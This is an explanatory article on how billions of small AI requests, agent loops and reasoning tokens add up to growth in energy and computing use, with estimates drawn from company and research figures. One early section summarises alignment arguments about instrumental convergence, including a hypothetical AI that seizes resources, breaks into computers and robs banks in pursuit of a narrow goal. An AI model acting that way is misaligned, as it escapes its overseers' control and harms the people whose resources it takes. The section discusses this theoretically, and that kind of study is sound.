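# How billions of small AI requests add up to growth in computing, energy and materials

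## What a bounded request is, and why the total is a separate question

A request is one job that a person or another program gives to an AI system, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or translation tool. The job might be to answer a question, fix a program or summarise a file. Most requests are small and soon finished. But companies handle billions of them, in data centres that depend on power plants, chip factories and mines, so the total use of resources can become large even if no single request uses much. How large the total becomes, and whether anything stops it growing, are questions of both measurement and economics. They also bear on a debate in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment theorists fear a machine that gathers resources without end in pursuit of a single goal. Others reply that systems doing limited jobs would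 have no reason to behave that way.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tenant pastes a 600-word letter from a landlord into a chatbot and asks for a three-sentence summary. The message crosses the internet to the edge of the provider's network, which routes it to a machine in a data centre. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version of that machine. It has a host, with an ordinary processor and memory, and one or more trays of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic also use electricity, as do cooling and power conversion.

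Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a piece of text, image or sound, and companies count and price AI use in tokens. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so the landlord's letter is about 800 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists 258 tokens for a small image, 32 for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video. A one-minute video clip therefore has about twenty times as many tokens as the letter.

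Then the model runs. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) and *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), a paper on speeding up the text-cutting step, describe the same two stages. The accelerators begin with "prefill", in which they process all the input tokens in parallel, store intermediate results for later use and produce the first token of the answer. They then "decode", producing the rest of the answer one token at a time and feeding each new token back through the model to get the next. Decoding stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text. The summary appears on the tenant's screen and the job ends.

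If the end marker never came, a fixed limit would stop the job. Each of Google's Gemini models has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output combined. OpenAI also limits both the context window and the output length, and the limits vary by model.

The length of the visible answer can be a poor measure of how much computing a request took. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and OpenAI leaves the tokens for these steps out of the displayed answer but bills for them as output. A follow-up question from the tenant is a new request, and the model receives the earlier exchange again as part of its input. Serving software avoids much of the repeated work by storing results from earlier turns, so that prefill covers only the new text.

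### Inference, training and agents

Everything in the tenant's example is inference, which means running a trained model to serve requests. A developer first has to train the model by adjusting its internal numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers also run many experiments along the way. In this field, "compute" means computing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. Research and training compute is the compute used to develop models rather than to serve requests.

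No single request sets off a training run, and figures for the energy a request uses often leave training out. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. That figure includes the accelerators, the host, the idle reserve machines and the cooling, but not training.

The tenant might want more than a summary. An AI agent could look up the local rules on rent increases, compare them with the claims in the landlord's letter and draft a reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. It gives examples of interaction such as creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other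 agents. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts the single pass of an ordinary request with an agent's repeated loops of reasoning, tool use and self-correction, each of which consumes tokens. So one job from the tenant can lead to many requests from the agent.

This makes "one request" hard to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a paper that considers whether regulators could use inference compute as a yardstick for agents, notes that it is not always clear what counts as a single run of inference. For example, an agent might store intermediate results that a different agent picks up later. No rule solves this perfectly, but a consistent one helps. One can treat the tenant's job as a single request that includes everything the agent did, or count every call to the model separately. The total is the same either way, but mixing the two methods counts the same work twice.

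### What makes a task bounded

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler wrote that services typically aim to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A bounded task therefore produces a limited result using limited resources and limited time. The online forum LessWrong defines an AI service in almost the same words.

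Drexler's standard example is translation. The system takes in a text, returns another text, and does nothing further with either. Drexler noted that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Such a system can still be complex. It might draw on knowledge of psychology, history and engineering far deeper than any human's and still only translate. A bounded task can also be large. A job that occupies a thousand machines for a month is bounded as long as its result, the number of machines and the running time are all limited.

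Alignment theorists fear a system whose goal has no natural end. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined a highly intelligent agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. The decimals never run out, and more computers would calculate more of them, so in many situations the agent has reason to acquire as many physical resources as it can. Bostrom called the general thesis instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, makes a similar point with a chess-playing robot. Its harmless-looking goal gives it reason to want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and so to break into computers and rob banks. A modest target may not prevent this. Bostrom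 considered an agent that aims to make just 32 paperclips. If gathering extra resources had no downside for the agent, it could keep doing so to check repeatedly that it really had made 32. By Drexler's definition that task is not bounded, because it limits the result but not the resources or time.

Drexler's claim about bounded tasks applies to the individual systems that perform them. He accepted that a whole economy of such systems could still tend to gather resources, and he called this a system-level tropism.

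### The arithmetic of the total

Let B be the most that any one request can use, in whatever unit is convenient: tokens, watt-hours, seconds of chip time. Let N be the number of requests in a year, and T the total that they use. Then

T ≤ N × B.

OpenAI's help page gives a small example of the same arithmetic. One of the company's older interfaces has a setting that makes the model write several candidate answers and return only some of them. With the setting at three, a request can generate up to three times the maximum length of a single answer, although the limit on each candidate stays the same.

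The inequality limits the total only for a given number of requests, N, because the limit on each request, B, does not restrict N. If no request can use more than 1,000 tokens, a million requests can use at most a billion tokens and a billion requests at most a trillion, though the limit on each request is the same. Even a proof that every AI system performs only bounded tasks would not limit N.

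Providers restrict how much a customer can use. OpenAI has rate limits and monthly limits on usage or spending, which are separate from its limits on the size of a request. These restrict how many requests one account can make, but the total can still grow as the number of accounts grows.

B can also change. A provider may give its next model a longer context window or a higher output limit. In year t, the inequality is T(t) ≤ N(t) × B(t), so the ceiling depends on how both factors change. Suppose, for illustration, that N grows by 50 per cent a year while B falls by 30 per cent. The ceiling still rises by 5 per cent a year, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. It would come down only if B fell by more than a third each year. N and B may not be independent, since cheaper requests can lead people to make more of them (economists call the resulting loss of savings "rebound").

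N × B is an upper limit. The actual total is N times the average use per request, and most requests presumably use far less than B. That average can rise for years while B stays the same, for instance if people start giving longer documents to the same models. The 0.24 watt-hours that Elsworth and colleagues measured is a median, meaning that half of the prompts used that much or less. It can't be used as B, which is a maximum, and multiplying it by N will give a total that is too low if a small share of prompts use far more than the rest. Compute for research and training has to be added separately, because the formula covers only what the accounts attribute to requests.

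### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Calling the growth of AI use "unbounded" can mean any of three things. Each needs different evidence, and the following sections cover them in turn.

The most literal meaning is that there is no limit in principle. On paper, if every request uses the same amount of a resource, enough requests will push the total past any figure. This can happen even when each request uses less than the last. Suppose that, compared with the first request, the second uses half as much, the third a third as much, and the hundredth a hundredth as much. The total still grows without limit, though very slowly, and a million requests use only about 14 times as much as the first. But if each request uses half as much as the one before it, the total never reaches twice the first. Whether the total has a limit therefore depends on how quickly the use per request falls.

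The literal claim of unlimited growth looks false for energy and materials, although a sum on paper can grow without limit. Even the superintelligence in Bostrom's paper, which sends self-copying probes across the universe, eventually has to stop acquiring material because the expansion of space carries the rest out of reach. It is much less clear whether the value of what AI systems produce must also stop growing.

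"Unbounded" can also mean that nobody has chosen to set a limit. The provider set one for the tenant's request by choosing a maximum output length, but nobody has set one for the number of requests the whole world may send in a year. That number may still stop rising, because people might run out of money or things to ask. Governments or companies could also set a cap, which is a fixed limit on a total, such as a region's electricity use, regardless of the number of users.

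Often, though, the word describes fast growth that will later meet a limit. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* refers to an "exponential surge" in token consumption. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, and the early part of a curve that later flattens out can look almost the same. Suppose that use doubles every year and that some physical limit lies at 1,000 times today's level. Use would reach that limit in about ten years, but after seven it would be only about an eighth of the way there. A researcher with seven years of perfect data on AI use might see no sign of the limit and would have to look for it elsewhere, such as in how quickly utilities can build power plants or how much people are willing to pay.

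## How many requests there are, and what one uses

The ceiling N × B depends on the most that one request can use. To estimate what AI systems really use, one needs averages, and it helps to separate the length of a request from the energy that each token takes. The electricity behind a company's AI work in a year is then

E = N × k × e + X.

N is again the number of requests, k the average number of tokens per request, e the average energy per token, and X the energy for everything other than serving requests, mainly research and training. The formula is true by definition, since N × k is the number of tokens and multiplying that by e gives the energy for serving. It shows which numbers an estimate needs, but it predicts nothing by itself.

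Changes in the first three factors multiply, as they do for the ceiling. If in one year the number of requests doubles, the tokens per request rise by half and the energy per token falls by 60 per cent, the energy for serving grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, or 20 per cent. The growth of the total is the average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares. If serving makes up 30 per cent of E, and X grows by 10 per cent, then E grows by 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 per cent. If serving keeps growing faster than X, its share rises and the growth of the total moves towards 20 per cent.

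The averages in the formula have to be means, but the best-known measurement of energy per request, Google's 0.24 watt-hours, is a median.

### What Google measured

Elsworth and colleagues used power readings from inside Google's data centres. They listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. For each model, they divided the electricity its machines used over a day or longer by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours, the host's processor and memory 0.06, and idle reserve machines and building overheads such as cooling 0.02 each.

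Besides training, the boundary leaves out data storage, the user's phone or laptop, and the internet connection to Google. Elsworth and colleagues also left out the network inside the data centre, whose share they judged negligible. The figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, so it excludes video, summaries in Google Search and requests from other companies' software. The choice of boundary makes a large difference. When they counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours.

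The median is also calculated in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They avoided a mean because a few prompts, with very many tokens or on models whose machines are often idle, use a disproportionate share of the energy. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but a total has to include those prompts. If 90 per cent of prompts went to a model that averages 0.24 watt-hours and 10 per cent to one that averages 5, Google's method would give 0.24, while the mean would be about 0.72. A total worked out from the median would then be about a third of the true figure.

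The way the median is constructed also affects the trend. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year before. They credited a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. This implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above the roughly 3 watt-hours that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for ChatGPT in 2023. If Google moved the middle prompt from a large model to a small one during the year, the median would have dropped all at once. The saving would be real for those prompts, but it would not mean that every kind of request used 33 times less energy, and a company can't repeat it every year.

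Estimates of the energy used by ordinary chat requests now roughly agree. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include the server and the building's overheads but not idle machines. A short chat answer used 0.34 watt-hours, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. Five independent estimates for mainstream chatbots agreed within a factor of 1.8, though one of them came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave no method. For a short typed question, 0.3 watt-hours is a reasonable round number.

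### Reasoning, video and agents

Other kinds of request use far more electricity. The energy figures below are Bahi's reference values. The last column shows how many requests of each kind would use as much electricity as a billion chat prompts at 0.3 watt-hours each.

| Request | Watt-hours | Number that equals a billion chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 1.2 | 250 million |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | about 100 million |
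| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | about 64 million |
| Very long input (about 100,000 tokens) | 40 | 7.5 million |
| Short video clip | 124 | 2.4 million |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 2 million |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. Of the 134 estimates, 98 come from models of how commercial services probably run, and only 22 from metering. The estimates for reasoning range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten come from one modelling study. For coding agents, analysts mostly multiplied token counts from their own usage logs by an assumed energy per token. The video figure is better supported because researchers metered open video models directly, though commercial models may differ.

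*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured the energy use of small models on consumer graphics cards. One model, which reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as models of similar design. That is close to the ratio of about 14 between Bahi's figures for a reasoning answer and a short chat answer.

There is little evidence on how much energy AI agents use. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, states that their energy use "remains largely unexplored". Part of the difficulty is choosing a unit. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measures the energy coding agents use per token and per task on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, counting the whole system rather than the chip alone. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*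 (2026) divides the energy of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of completed tasks.

Measuring energy per completed task instead of per attempt can reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, an agent that uses 100 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds four times in five would use 125 watt-hours per completed task. A compressed version that uses 80 watt-hours per attempt but succeeds only half the time would use 160 per completed task, even though it uses less energy per attempt and may well use less per token.

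### A billion prompts a day

A billion prompts a day at 0.3 watt-hours each use 300 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.11 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at roughly 485 terawatt-hours. The research firm Gartner, which Bahi quotes, estimated 447. By either estimate, a billion daily prompts make up about 0.02 per cent of the total. To use all 485 terawatt-hours, people would have to type about 4.4 trillion prompts a day, more than 500 for each person alive.

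A billion is a round number, but a more accurate one would not change the result much. Feedough, a website that compiles company statistics, reports 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day, though it is a weak source. If that figure is right and the average prompt uses 3 watt-hours, ten times the figure for a short answer, the queries would use 2.7 terawatt-hours a year, still under 1 per cent of the total.

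Most of the rest is not used for AI. Gartner expects servers built for AI to use 31 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2026, about 175 of 565 terawatt-hours. The remainder goes to cooling and to ordinary computing, such as websites, storage and business software. Besides typed chat, the AI servers run research, training and all the heavier requests in the table.

Those heavier requests can matter even if there are fewer of them. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, a November 2026 interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, reported that ChatGPT users create 1.5 billion images a week. At 1.2 watt-hours each, those images use 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the billion daily prompts. Agents could add much more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers in the world and cites a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent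 of developers used AI every day. If that share of engineers, about 14 million people, each gave an agent ten tasks a day, at Bahi's 150 watt-hours per task, the agents would use 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, 70 times as much as the billion daily prompts. The ten tasks are an assumption, but even one task a day would use seven times as much as the prompts.

One can also try to apply the identity to the whole world. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). That makes N × k about 160 quadrillion tokens a year. Estimating e is harder. Bahi's value for a chat about a long document is 2.9 watt-hours for about 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the world's tokens would take about 46 terawatt-hours a year.

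Epoch AI's own model of the hardware implies much less. Calibrated against real test runs, it estimates that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion output tokens a second. This assumes that they run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and that each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At the same ratio of input to output, the world's 160 quadrillion tokens a year include only about 560 million output tokens a second. Serving them would occupy less than 3 per cent of those chips, which make up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It would therefore take about 1 per cent of AI's electricity, perhaps 2 terawatt-hours a year.

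The two answers differ by a factor of more than twenty, and both are open to doubt. The values that Bahi collected rest largely on assumptions about the hardware and efficiency of commercial services. Epoch AI assumes new chips that are always fully loaded, and a model that is probably smaller than the leading closed ones. The true figure presumably lies between the two. But even 46 terawatt-hours is about a tenth of what all data centres use, and about a quarter of what Gartner expects AI servers to use in 2026.

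Companies nonetheless describe a shortage of chips. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still "supply constrained". A company can have spare capacity for short requests and still have too few chips for long ones. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, as in some long coding sessions, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second, a fortieth as many. It also estimates that if every developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Chips busy with research and training cannot serve any of that demand.

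### Users, requests and tokens

Companies readily publish user numbers, sometimes publish token counts and almost never publish request counts. At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. By July 2026, the company's models reached over a billion people, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), and in November Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, adds that Meta claimed more than a billion users for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24 also notes that Google and Meta count monthly users, while OpenAI counts weekly users. Many people also use more than one assistant, so the numbers can't be added up.

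User numbers also don't show how much each person uses AI. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that the Gemini app grew from 400 million to over 900 million monthly users in a year, while its daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled, which added more to the growth than the new users did. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, found a smaller rise among people on individual ChatGPT plans, who sent about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

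Google has the longest public series of token counts. The totals for 2024, May 2025 and May 2026 in the table below come from Pichai's speech at I/O, Google's developer conference. VectorShift, a software company, lists the two totals in between in a summary of an earnings call by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The last column covers Google's application programming interface (API), which other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. The API figures come from Google (2025), Google's *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai's two speeches and, for October 2026, a Pichai statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

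| Date | All Google products, tokens a month | API, tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion |
| Early 2026 | – | over 10 billion |
| Spring 2026 | – | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | about 19 billion |
| July 2026 | – | about 22 billion |
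| October 2026 | – | nearly 32 billion |

The total grew unusually fast between May and July 2025, when it doubled, rising by about 43 per cent a month. Growth then slowed to about 10 per cent a month, adding a third over the three months to October. That slower pace was not unusual, since the total grew by about 14 per cent a month from October 2025 to May 2026.

The cause of the leap is uncertain, but it could have been a single change, such as switching on AI summaries for many more searches or moving a product to a model that reasons at length. Either would raise the count once, and growth would then slow to the rate at which use by people and programs is growing. Demand through the API shows no sign of weakening. The API figures rose by more than 40 per cent in the quarter after October 2025, and over the year to October 2026 they grew by 13 to 14 per cent a month, about the same rate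 as the total.

Traffic on OpenAI's API also grew, from 6 billion tokens a minute at the time of the 2025 conference to more than 15 billion later, by OpenAI's own count. ChatGPT's weekly users went from 800 million to 900 million in the same period, so most of the growth in API traffic can't have come from a growing number of people.

These counts also allow a rough test of the identity. From May 2024 to May 2025, Google's tokens grew 49-fold while the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold. Even if energy per token had also fallen 33-fold in every Google product, which is a generous assumption, the energy for serving would have risen by about half. Over the following year tokens grew nearly sevenfold, so energy per token had to fall by about 85 per cent to keep serving energy level. Pichai credits Google's newest chips with up to twice the performance per watt. Even if they had replaced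 all the older chips, better models and software would have had to cut energy per token by a further factor of more than three.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of demand

Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. They are a reasonable guide to how much text, sound and video AI systems process, but they have several faults as a measure of people's demand for AI.

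Most of the tokens are probably input. Epoch AI thinks that Google's total very likely includes both input and output, and in a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, eight in every nine are input. Much of the input may be earlier conversation, sent again at each turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the user and the model produce 5,000 tokens in ten turns, but a provider that counts everything the model receives or writes will record up to 27,500. Doubling the conversation to twenty turns would nearly quadruple the count, to 105,000.

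A token from a small model also counts the same as one from a large model. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $1.20 for a million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Luna and $12 for a million from GPT-5.6 Terra. Price is an imperfect guide to how much computing a model uses, but a tenfold gap suggests a big difference. If a provider moves half its traffic to a much smaller model, its energy use can fall while its token count keeps rising.

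Engineering changes can raise or lower the token count. After OpenAI improved how GPT-5.6 Sol keeps its earlier reasoning and manages long inputs, the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Measured by tokens alone, this would look like a large drop in use. Reasoning models raise the count because they write many more tokens for the same question. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro handled three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could mean more users, longer answers or both.

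Demand depends on price, and a count of tokens records only what providers managed to serve at the prices of the time. When chips are scarce, the count partly reflects the supply of chips. When a product is free, or runs a model without the user asking, the count includes tokens that nobody would have paid for. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake" and want the finished job. Finished jobs would be a better unit, but companies don't publish counts of them.

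### Who makes the requests

A request can start when a person types or speaks it, when a product runs a model by default, or when one program sends it to another. Public counts exist only for requests that people type into chatbots, and those counts are rough.

Search is the largest known example of AI running by default. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, nearly three times as many as the Gemini app had in May 2026. Someone who looks up a football score may not have meant to use a language model. Pichai reported in July that AI features lead people to search more, so the default may raise the number of searches as well as the computing each one uses. Google does not publish how many summaries it generates or how often it can reuse a stored one.

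Google's token figures can be partly broken down by use. In May 2026 its API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 830 trillion a month, which was about a quarter of Google's total. The share was almost the same in October 2025. Google's own programmers used more than three trillion tokens a day through AI developer tools, about another 3 per cent of the total. If the total includes both figures, as seems likely, the remaining 70 per cent or so comes from Google's other products, including Search and the Gemini app, which the public figures don't separate.

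OpenAI publishes no token count for ChatGPT, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI cites an average of 6,800 tokens per request from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. If each of the 2.5 billion daily queries in Feedough's figure used that many, chat would total about 510 trillion tokens a month, compared with about 650 trillion through OpenAI's API. The two figures come from different dates, and OpenRouter's customers may send longer requests than people chatting do. Still, programs probably send OpenAI at least as many tokens as people's chats do.

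Some requests sent through the API do start with a person, though. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may use the API to pass each question a customer types to OpenAI or Google. Consumer apps also generate requests that no person makes. Besides the supporting models that Elsworth and colleagues counted, Google's Gemini app now offers an agent called Spark, which runs day and night on its own virtual machine in Google's data centres. A person set it up, perhaps weeks ago, but does not type each request it sends.

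Technology companies' own use of AI shows most clearly what happens when programs make most of the requests. Agentic work through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8 per cent of weekly output tokens "across OpenAI", which seems to mean use by its staff rather than its customers. Friar reported that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. At Google, the tokens that employees used through AI developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. Both companies are among the heaviest users in the world and have cheap access to their own models, so other firms may not adopt their habits as quickly.

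Such use can go far beyond what people type. Epoch AI cites a figure of 60 trillion tokens used by Meta's 85,000 employees in one month, or about 23 million per employee per day. A fast typist working nonstop for eight hours would produce about 40,000. Almost all of the tokens must therefore have come from files, earlier text that programs sent again and the models' own output. The number of employees and the time they had to type hardly limited Meta's total.

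## How much work a single request can set off

A developer can type one sentence and leave an agent to process millions of tokens. Almost all of them come from reasoning that the developer never sees, text that the model receives repeatedly, failed attempts, and extra agents.

### From one reply to four million tokens

The simplest addition to the work a request sets off is hidden reasoning, the text a model writes before its reply. Anthropic notes in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the default allowance for "thinking" can be tens of thousands of tokens per request. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply, it has produced almost 70 times as much text as the user reads. Reasoning tokens count as output, for which Anthropic charges about five times as much as for input, according to its *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*.

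An agent uses a great deal of input because each time it opens a file or runs a test, its software sends the model a new request containing the result and the whole conversation so far. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) calls this a "context snowball".

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens AI agents use on coding tasks. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 real faults from open-source software and ran each model four times on each fault. For comparison, they counted the tokens in ordinary chats about code and in coding puzzles that a model answers in a single reply.

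| Task | Total tokens | Input tokens per output token | Input (approx.) | Output (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzle, one reply | 1,190 | 0.16 | 160 | 1,030 |
| Chat about code | 3,390 | 1.33 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| Fault given to an agent | 4.17 million | 154 | 4.14 million | 27,000 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other two and are approximate because the ratios are averages. The agent writes about 18 times as much as the model in the chat but receives more than 2,000 times as much.

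One of the 500 faults was in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 31 rounds on it. It started by planning, and by round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the fault. It wrote a debugging script in round 17, ran tests in round 23, ran more tests and deleted its temporary files in round 28, and summarised the fix in round 31. In a chat, the model might have read the description, suggested a correction and left the rest of the work to the developer.

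As in a long chat, the repeated input grows faster than the number of rounds. If the conversation starts with c tokens and each round adds a, then over n rounds the model receives

n × c + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. Suppose that c is 10,000 and a is 2,000. After 31 rounds the model has received 1.24 million tokens. After 62 rounds it has received 4.4 million, although the conversation itself is only about 130,000 tokens long. Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but with a steady addition per round it is quadratic.

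The gap in cost is smaller than the gap in tokens, because providers charge less for repeated input when they can reuse stored results. When Bai and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million stored input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If 95 per cent of the agent's input came from storage, the average task in the table would cost about a dollar and the chat just under two cents. The agent would then cost about 60 times as much as the chat while using about 1,200 times as many tokens. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that reading stored input was the largest part of the cost of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of the work.

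The number of tokens a task will use is hard to predict. Of the four runs of each task, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little. Of the faults that experts thought a programmer could fix in less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent took more tokens to fix than the average fault they thought would take more than an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were nearly always too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

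### Retries and teams of agents

An agent that fails at a task can try again, but each attempt uses more tokens. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, counted the tokens used by repeated attempts at a set of 500 programming tasks. Its starting model took up to five attempts and an average of 8.22 million tokens per task to solve half of the set. To solve 60 per cent, it took up to ten attempts and an average of 13.57 million tokens per task. The model used about 16 million tokens for each task solved in the first half, and more than 50 million for each additional one. After better training, the model solved half of the set with at most two attempts and an average of 3.15 million tokens per task.

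An agent can also start other agents, each with its own copy of the background material and its own growing conversation. Anthropic says a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the agents plan before they act. Some of the extra work is checking. In ChatDev, a system whose agents take on different roles in software development, code review alone used 59 per cent of the tokens, according to an analysis cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

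In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a much larger job at Anthropic. Carlini asked 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The software that ran them had no stopping point, because a loop started a new session with the same instructions whenever an agent finished a piece of work.

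### Ten thousand agents on one question

The largest published example is a mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow could become infinite in a finite time. The problem is unusually well defined as a request, because it has an official wording in four versions and a computer can check a proposed proof.

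OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to solve the problem. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous problems, giving different groups different versions of each. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. Staff moved agents from other problems to this one when it began to look promising, and also passed useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof after about 88 hours. Writing it in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, took another 17 hours.

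If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, as many as Bai and colleagues' agents would write in nearly five million average tasks. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which fits the executives' figure. The calculation leaves out input tokens, and OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs it has not published.

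The job ended once the agents had a proof, but nothing in the question limited the resources they could use to find one. OpenAI also asked its agents whether a similar breakdown can happen in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The two questions look similar, but the first took roughly 176 times as much work. If the agents had needed another month to answer it, whether they continued would have depended only on OpenAI's willingness to keep paying.

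### Whether more computing always helps

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that demand of this kind has no natural saturation point, unlike demand for earlier uses of computing. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in data centres rose by 550 per cent, but their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent. Machines became more efficient, and each new use, such as video streaming, eventually levelled off as people had enough of it.

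Wiesner and colleagues think that reasoning models remove the second of these brakes. Earlier language models learned from human writing, and once developers had used most of the good text, further training brought smaller gains. Reasoning models can generate and grade their own practice problems. They can also use extra computing on the request itself, by following longer chains of thought, exploring more alternatives or checking their work. Wiesner and colleagues argue that as long as this improves the answer, users and developers will have a reason to buy more computing, and will use any savings from better chips or software for deeper reasoning.

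The argument is weakest where it moves from "more computing improves the answer" to "demand has no saturation point". Wiesner and colleagues themselves describe performance as rising with exponential investment, which means that each equal gain costs several times as much as the one before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points, and that a right answer is worth $1,000 to the person asking. Each tenfold increase is then worth $100. Going from $10 to $100 costs an extra $90, which is just worthwhile. Going from $100 to $1,000 costs an extra $900, so the person would stop at $100 even though spending more would still improve the answer. If a right answer were worth $1 million, it would make sense to spend $100,000. How much computing a request can use therefore depends heavily on how much the answer is worth.

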